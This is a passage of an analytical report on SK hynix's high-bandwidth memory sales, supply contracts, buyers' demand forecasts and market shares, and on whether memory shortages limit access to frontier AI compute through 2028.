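The accounts are consistent with sales of HBM for a custom chip, but also with sales of ordinary server memory. 권 notes that SK hynix sells large American technology companies HBM3E, HBM4, ordinary DRAM and NAND flash, which is used for storage. 박 attributes third-quarter growth to server DRAM and data-centre storage drives as well as HBM4. A cloud company building data centres quickly would need all of these products, even if it filled the data centres with Nvidia's GPUs.

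Customer B is also too small to explain most of the fall in Nvidia's share of SK hynix's revenue. Excluding Customer B's spending from the 2026 total would raise that share only from 13.35% to 15.4%, still far below the 27.3% of a year earlier. For custom chips to explain the rest of the fall, HBM sales to several smaller customers would have had to grow enormously. Broadcom and Amazon could be among those customers, each with less than 10% of revenue, but the accounts contain no figures for them.

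SK hynix's reported sales for Google's Ironwood partly support this explanation. But Samsung reportedly overtook SK hynix as a supplier to Google in the second half of 2025, just as Nvidia's share of SK hynix's revenue was starting to fall. SK hynix's custom HBM projects with major customers are still in development, so they can't explain past sales.

Both explanations could be partly right. Price rises for ordinary memory probably caused most of the fall in Nvidia's share, because they were large enough to do so and affected more than two-thirds of SK hynix's sales. HBM sales for custom chips may well have grown too, but the amount can't be worked out from the revenue shares.

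### What is missing from the accounts

In its prospectus, SK hynix divides its sales mainly into DRAM, at 77.3% of the total in the first quarter of 2026, and NAND flash, at 22.0%. The DRAM figure includes HBM as well as memory for servers, phones and personal computers. The customer percentages cover all products, so even the figure for Nvidia may include memory other than HBM, such as the graphics DRAM in its gaming cards.

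The same accounts are therefore consistent with very different Nvidia shares of SK hynix's HBM sales. Suppose the 17.6 trillion won Nvidia spent with SK hynix in the first half of 2026 all went on HBM. If Customer B bought only server memory and storage, and the remaining customers bought 5 trillion won of HBM between them, Nvidia's share was 78%. If half of Customer B's spending was on HBM, and the remaining customers bought 9 trillion won of it, Nvidia's share was 50%. These HBM splits are hypothetical, but SK hynix would have published the same revenue and customer percentages in both cases.

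Outside estimates of HBM revenue have the same weakness. 권 and 박 reported that Bernstein, an American research firm, estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That would be an important change from the first quarter, when SK hynix had more than half the market, but readers can't confirm it or rule it out from SK hynix's revenue split between DRAM and NAND.

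SK hynix could show whether its HBM sales have become more diverse without naming any customers. It would need to publish its total HBM revenue and the revenue from its largest HBM customer for the same period in 2025 and 2026. If the largest customer's share had fallen, sales would have become more diverse. The number of bits sold to that customer and to all the others would show whether the change came from volume or price. To trace the memory to particular chips, SK hynix would also have to break down its sales to design partners such as Broadcom by the company whose chip the memory was for.

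## Contracts, forecasts and access to frontier compute

SK hynix's long-term agreements suggest that AMD, Google and Amazon will be competing with Nvidia for scarce memory until at least 2028, as do estimates of how much HBM each buyer wants. The company described the agreements on its earnings call of 28 October 2026.

### The long-term agreements

SK hynix's agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of its total production capacity in 2027 and 2028. They usually last five years. 권 and 박 report that some customers have asked for longer terms.

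SK hynix also said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but it hasn't signed contracts for all of that output. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026) separates the contracted volume from the demand that SK hynix is still discussing with customers. Up to half of the 2027 and 2028 output that the company counts as sold is therefore based on customers' purchase plans. SK hynix thinks those plans are very likely to become orders. But it wants to keep its uncontracted capacity flexible, so a buyer without an agreement may still get some of it.

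Some agreements include a deposit, according to *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망* (박 and 권, 2026). A customer that backs out presumably risks losing the deposit, which should discourage buyers from reserving more than they need.

Prices follow the market within a range that SK hynix and the customer agree on in advance. The ranges are secret, but suppose one ran from $3 to $5 per gigabit. If the market price rose to $6, the customer would pay $5, and if it fell to $2, the customer would pay $3. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that price ceilings of this kind apply to about half of all DRAM purchases.

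Customers want more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix can supply, and the company hasn't explained how it divides its supply among them. Its prospectus warns investors that customers who get too little may go to other suppliers or redesign their products to need less of its memory. It also warns of political and legal trouble over shortages, and mentions an antitrust suit that indirect buyers of ordinary DRAM filed in California in June 2026. These risks give SK hynix reasons not to neglect smaller customers, but don't guarantee any customer a share.

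Buyers can make a limited supply of memory chips go further by using shorter stacks. A 12-high HBM4 stack in AMD's MI455X holds 36 GB. An 8-high HBM4E stack made from 4 GB chips would hold 32 GB, which is 11% less, but use a third fewer chips. At eight stacks per accelerator, 192 memory chips would equip three accelerators instead of two. The saving in silicon is smaller, because a higher-capacity chip usually takes up more of the wafer. The shorter stack needn't be slower, because the number of data lines doesn't depend on the stack's height.

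*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) mentions rumours that Nvidia is one of the customers making this change. If the rumours are true, even the largest HBM buyer can't get all the HBM it wants.

### How much HBM buyers want in 2028

In August 2026 the Korean brokerage Meritz Securities estimated buyers' HBM purchase plans for 2028 from enquiries in the supply chain. Its figures, reported in *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?* (박, 2026), cover purchases from all memory makers.

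| Buyer | HBM wanted in 2028 (billion gigabits) |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | 35–40 |
| Nvidia | 30 |
| Google | 20 |
| AMD | 10 |
| Total | 95–100 |
| Forecast for the whole market, from Gartner and others | about 55 |

Nvidia accounts for less than a third of the total. If these plans were carried out, most of the HBM on the list would go into chips designed by other companies.

AMD's 10 billion gigabits is 1.25 billion gigabytes, enough for about 2.9 million MI455Xs at 432 GB each, or 40,000 Helios racks. AMD will probably be selling a newer chip by 2028, and if that chip had twice the memory, the same amount would equip only 1.45 million of them.

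#### Double counting

Broadcom buys HBM for Google's TPUs, so some memory may appear in both companies' figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research organisation estimates chip makers' use of components, avoids this problem by assigning the memory in TPUs to Google alone. Meritz's published figures don't show how it handled the overlap, but the two extremes are easy to calculate:

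**no overlap: 95 to 100 billion Gb, or 1.7 to 1.8 times the market forecast**

**all of Google's 20 billion inside Broadcom's figure: 75 to 80 billion Gb, or 1.4 to 1.5 times the forecast**

Double counting can't explain the whole excess, then. The list also leaves out Amazon and every smaller buyer.

#### Over-ordering

A buyer that expects to receive half of what it requests has a reason to request double. It may also ask Samsung and SK hynix for the same memory and accept whichever offer comes first. SK hynix said in the prospectus that customers may order because they expect shortages and that real demand may be lower than their orders.

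If Google's figure is entirely included in Broadcom's, the four buyers' real needs would total 55 billion gigabits only if they were requesting 36–45% more than they needed. Even then, nothing would be left for Amazon. The buyers could be overstating their needs by that much, since a plan for 2028 costs them nothing until they sign a contract or pay a deposit. TrendForce found that North American cloud companies kept ordering extra server memory after they had finished negotiating long-term agreements, so they may have still needed more or been stockpiling.

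The comparison is also flawed. Market researchers forecast sales, which can't exceed what the industry makes, so requests will exceed the forecast in any shortage. The Meritz figures are good evidence that buyers expect an HBM shortage in 2028, but probably exaggerate its size.

### Why supply grows slowly

SK hynix expects its newest plant, M15X in Cheongju, to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, about 14 months after its cleanroom opened in October 2025. The plant started its first wafers in early 2026. At Yongin, where construction began in February 2025, the company plans to open the first cleanroom in the first quarter of 2027. At the same pace, that cleanroom would reach full output in spring 2028. Meritz similarly expects new investment to raise output only from the middle of 2028. Counterpoint Research expects the industry's main new factories to start production that year, according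 to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

Memory makers can convert existing DRAM lines sooner, but they would then make much less ordinary memory. HBM chips are larger and harder to make, and Meritz estimates that each gigabit of HBM takes the capacity needed for three to four gigabits of ordinary DRAM. Supplying AMD's 10 billion gigabits would therefore use capacity that could otherwise make 30 to 40 billion gigabits of memory for servers, phones and computers.

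At 2026 prices, memory makers earned less from HBM than from the ordinary DRAM it displaced. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives TrendForce's average HBM price as $1.67 per gigabit, rising to $3.70 in 2027. Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. At that price, the three to four gigabits of DRAM displaced by one gigabit of HBM would sell for $5.70 to $7.60, several times as much as the HBM. The comparison is rough because it mixes two firms' data and ignores assembly costs, but it explains why HBM prices have to rise so steeply. SK hynix says its agreed 2027 prices will considerably narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

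Caution about overbuilding slows the expansion of supply further. SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023, after a glut. It now plans to put up factory buildings early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. The company expects the shortage to last until 2030. It has an interest in customers believing this while it negotiates long contracts, and there is little independent support for the date. EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026) quotes AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, on shortages through 2030, but he was repeating what some memory suppliers expect.

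### The three makers' shares

The research firm IDC estimates that SK hynix had 56.4% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint's figures are close to that for the first quarter and show Samsung catching up in the second. Counterpoint's figures come from 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, and those for Micron come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The forecast is by the Swiss bank UBS.

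| Period | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026, by revenue | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026, by revenue | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| 2027 forecast, by bits shipped | 39% | 41% | not given |

Bernstein estimated that Samsung had $8.7 billion of HBM revenue in the third quarter and SK hynix had $7.6 billion. It based this on export statistics for the Korean regions where each company makes HBM.

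The estimate is uncertain because Bernstein and Counterpoint differ on the second quarter. Bernstein estimates that from the second quarter to the third, Samsung's revenue grew 33% and SK hynix's grew 11%, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix. Counterpoint estimated that SK hynix was 50% larger than Samsung in that quarter. If Counterpoint's second-quarter comparison and Bernstein's growth rates are both right, SK hynix was still about 25% larger than Samsung in the third quarter.

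The $7.6 billion figure, about 10 trillion won, is also hard to reconcile with SK hynix's accounts, which show that the customer presumed to be Nvidia spent at least 17.4 trillion won with the company that quarter. If both figures are right, at least 7 trillion won of that spending went on memory other than HBM. This is possible, because Nvidia needs a lot of ordinary DRAM for the processors in its Vera Rubin racks, but it would mean that HBM makes up a much smaller share of Nvidia's purchases from SK hynix than most people assume. Samsung is clearly gaining on SK hynix, but it is uncertain whether Samsung has already passed it.

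For a company trying to buy HBM, which supplier ranks first matters less than the combined share of the top two. SK hynix and Samsung together had 79% of revenue in the first quarter and 83% in the second, and Micron had nearly all the rest.

### Which AI developers use these chips

Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. Amazon said that month that it was running a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. OpenAI agreed in the same month to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, starting with the MI450. It is also developing a custom chip with Broadcom.

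Half a million Trainium2 chips, at 96 GB each, hold about 0.4 billion gigabits of HBM. AMD reportedly wants 26 times that amount for 2028. The next round of clusters will need far more memory than these developers' first clusters did.

### Whether memory decides who gets compute

The case that HBM limits access to frontier compute has four premises:

1. AMD's GPUs and custom chips let AI developers depend less on Nvidia.
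2. These chips need HBM from the same three makers that supply Nvidia.
3. Those makers can't add much HBM before 2028.
4. They commit much of their output years ahead, to customers who can promise to buy a lot.

If all four hold, early and well-funded buyers secure compute, and everyone else waits or pays more.

The first premise is mostly true, though a custom chip that uses Nvidia's NVHBM design would bring back some of the dependence. The second is hard to dispute, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025. The evidence on factories supports the third.

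Access also depends on whether a buyer can finance the memory. At TrendForce's average price for 2027, AMD's 10 billion gigabits of HBM would cost $37 billion. TrendForce puts HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, so the memory in one MI455X would cost roughly $10,000 to $19,000. HBM made up 63% of spending on AI chip components by late 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. A start-up with a good accelerator design but no way to finance the memory would have trouble making the chip in quantity.

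#### Other suppliers and new factories

A buyer that SK hynix turns away can try Samsung, but Samsung has sold all its HBM4 for 2027 and has long-term agreements with ten customers covering 60–70% of its capacity, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026). Competition between the two could still get a buyer better terms, but it can't increase the supply of memory in 2027.

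New capacity is a better objection because it limits how long the argument holds. SK hynix aims to double its wafer capacity within five years, or about 15% a year, and denser chips will add to that growth. But on the call, the company cited forecasts that the AI data-centre market will grow about 40% a year until 2030. If both figures are right, new factories won't end the shortage quickly.

If demand for HBM weakened, early buyers would be stuck with five-year agreements and minimum prices, while those who had waited could buy cheaply. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, warns of possible overcapacity later on. SK hynix told investors that AI spending by governments and ordinary companies would make up for any cuts by big technology firms (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "빅테크 투자 줄어도 다른 수요가 보완…AI 수요 견조"*). It was more cautious in its prospectus,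 citing Google's TurboQuant, which compresses the data that language models hold in memory, as an example of technology that could reduce the need for HBM.

#### Renting instead of buying

AI developers don't need to buy HBM. Anthropic has had access to huge numbers of TPUs and Trainium chips because Google and Amazon obtained the memory and rent out the computing power. Smaller developers can rent smaller amounts without dealing with a memory maker or paying a deposit.

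Renting seriously weakens any version of the argument in which each developer must secure its own memory. But it only changes who uses the accelerators, and the total still depends on how many the cloud companies can build. Google and Amazon also need accelerators for their own products. When a memory shortage leaves too few to go round, they decide how many to rent out and to whom, and a developer that can commit billions of dollars in advance is likely to get priority.

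#### Packaging and power

HBM is only one of the things an accelerator needs. The number of working accelerators can't exceed the smallest of these four limits:

- HBM stacks available ÷ stacks per accelerator
- packages that chip assemblers can complete
- processor dies that chipmakers can supply
- accelerators that the available electricity can run

If packaging is the tightest limit on AI chip production, extra HBM goes unused. Most AI chips use CoWoS, TSMC's process for mounting the processor and its memory together. Epoch AI found that the four big chip designers used over 90% of both CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. It concluded that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks that year.

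The move to shorter stacks suggests that memory had become a tighter constraint than packaging by late 2026, at least for some buyers. A company short of packaging would want as much memory as possible in each package. Accepting less memory per accelerator in order to equip more of them makes sense only if there is packaging for the additional accelerators. However, the explanation for the change comes from SK hynix, and a customer could also prefer shorter stacks because they are easier to make.

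Electricity may be the next limit. If, for illustration, each MI455X needed 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 2.9 million of them would need over 7 gigawatts, more than the total capacity covered by OpenAI's agreement with AMD. For 2027, SK hynix cited forecasts that cloud companies' approved power capacity would more than double, while it expected industry DRAM supply to allow growth of only about 25%. Memory would then be the tighter limit, provided the companies can connect the power they have approval for.

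The argument is strongest for 2027 and early 2028, when the makers have already committed much of their output and few new factories will be producing. After that, it depends on forecasts of demand that could easily be wrong.

#### HBM as a point of control

Concentrated supply also interests people who study how governments could regulate AI through computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power suits regulation because governments can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because very few companies produce the chips. HBM production is also concentrated in very few companies. Epoch AI lists HBM as one of three main bottlenecks, along with advanced processor wafers and CoWoS, and TSMC dominates the other two. The United States has restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024.

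SK hynix would be less useful for controlling what AI developers do with their chips. It knows how many stacks it sold to Broadcom, but it may not know how many went into TPUs, and it has no reason to know which of those TPUs Google rents to Anthropic. A regulator would have to ask the cloud company who was training a large model.
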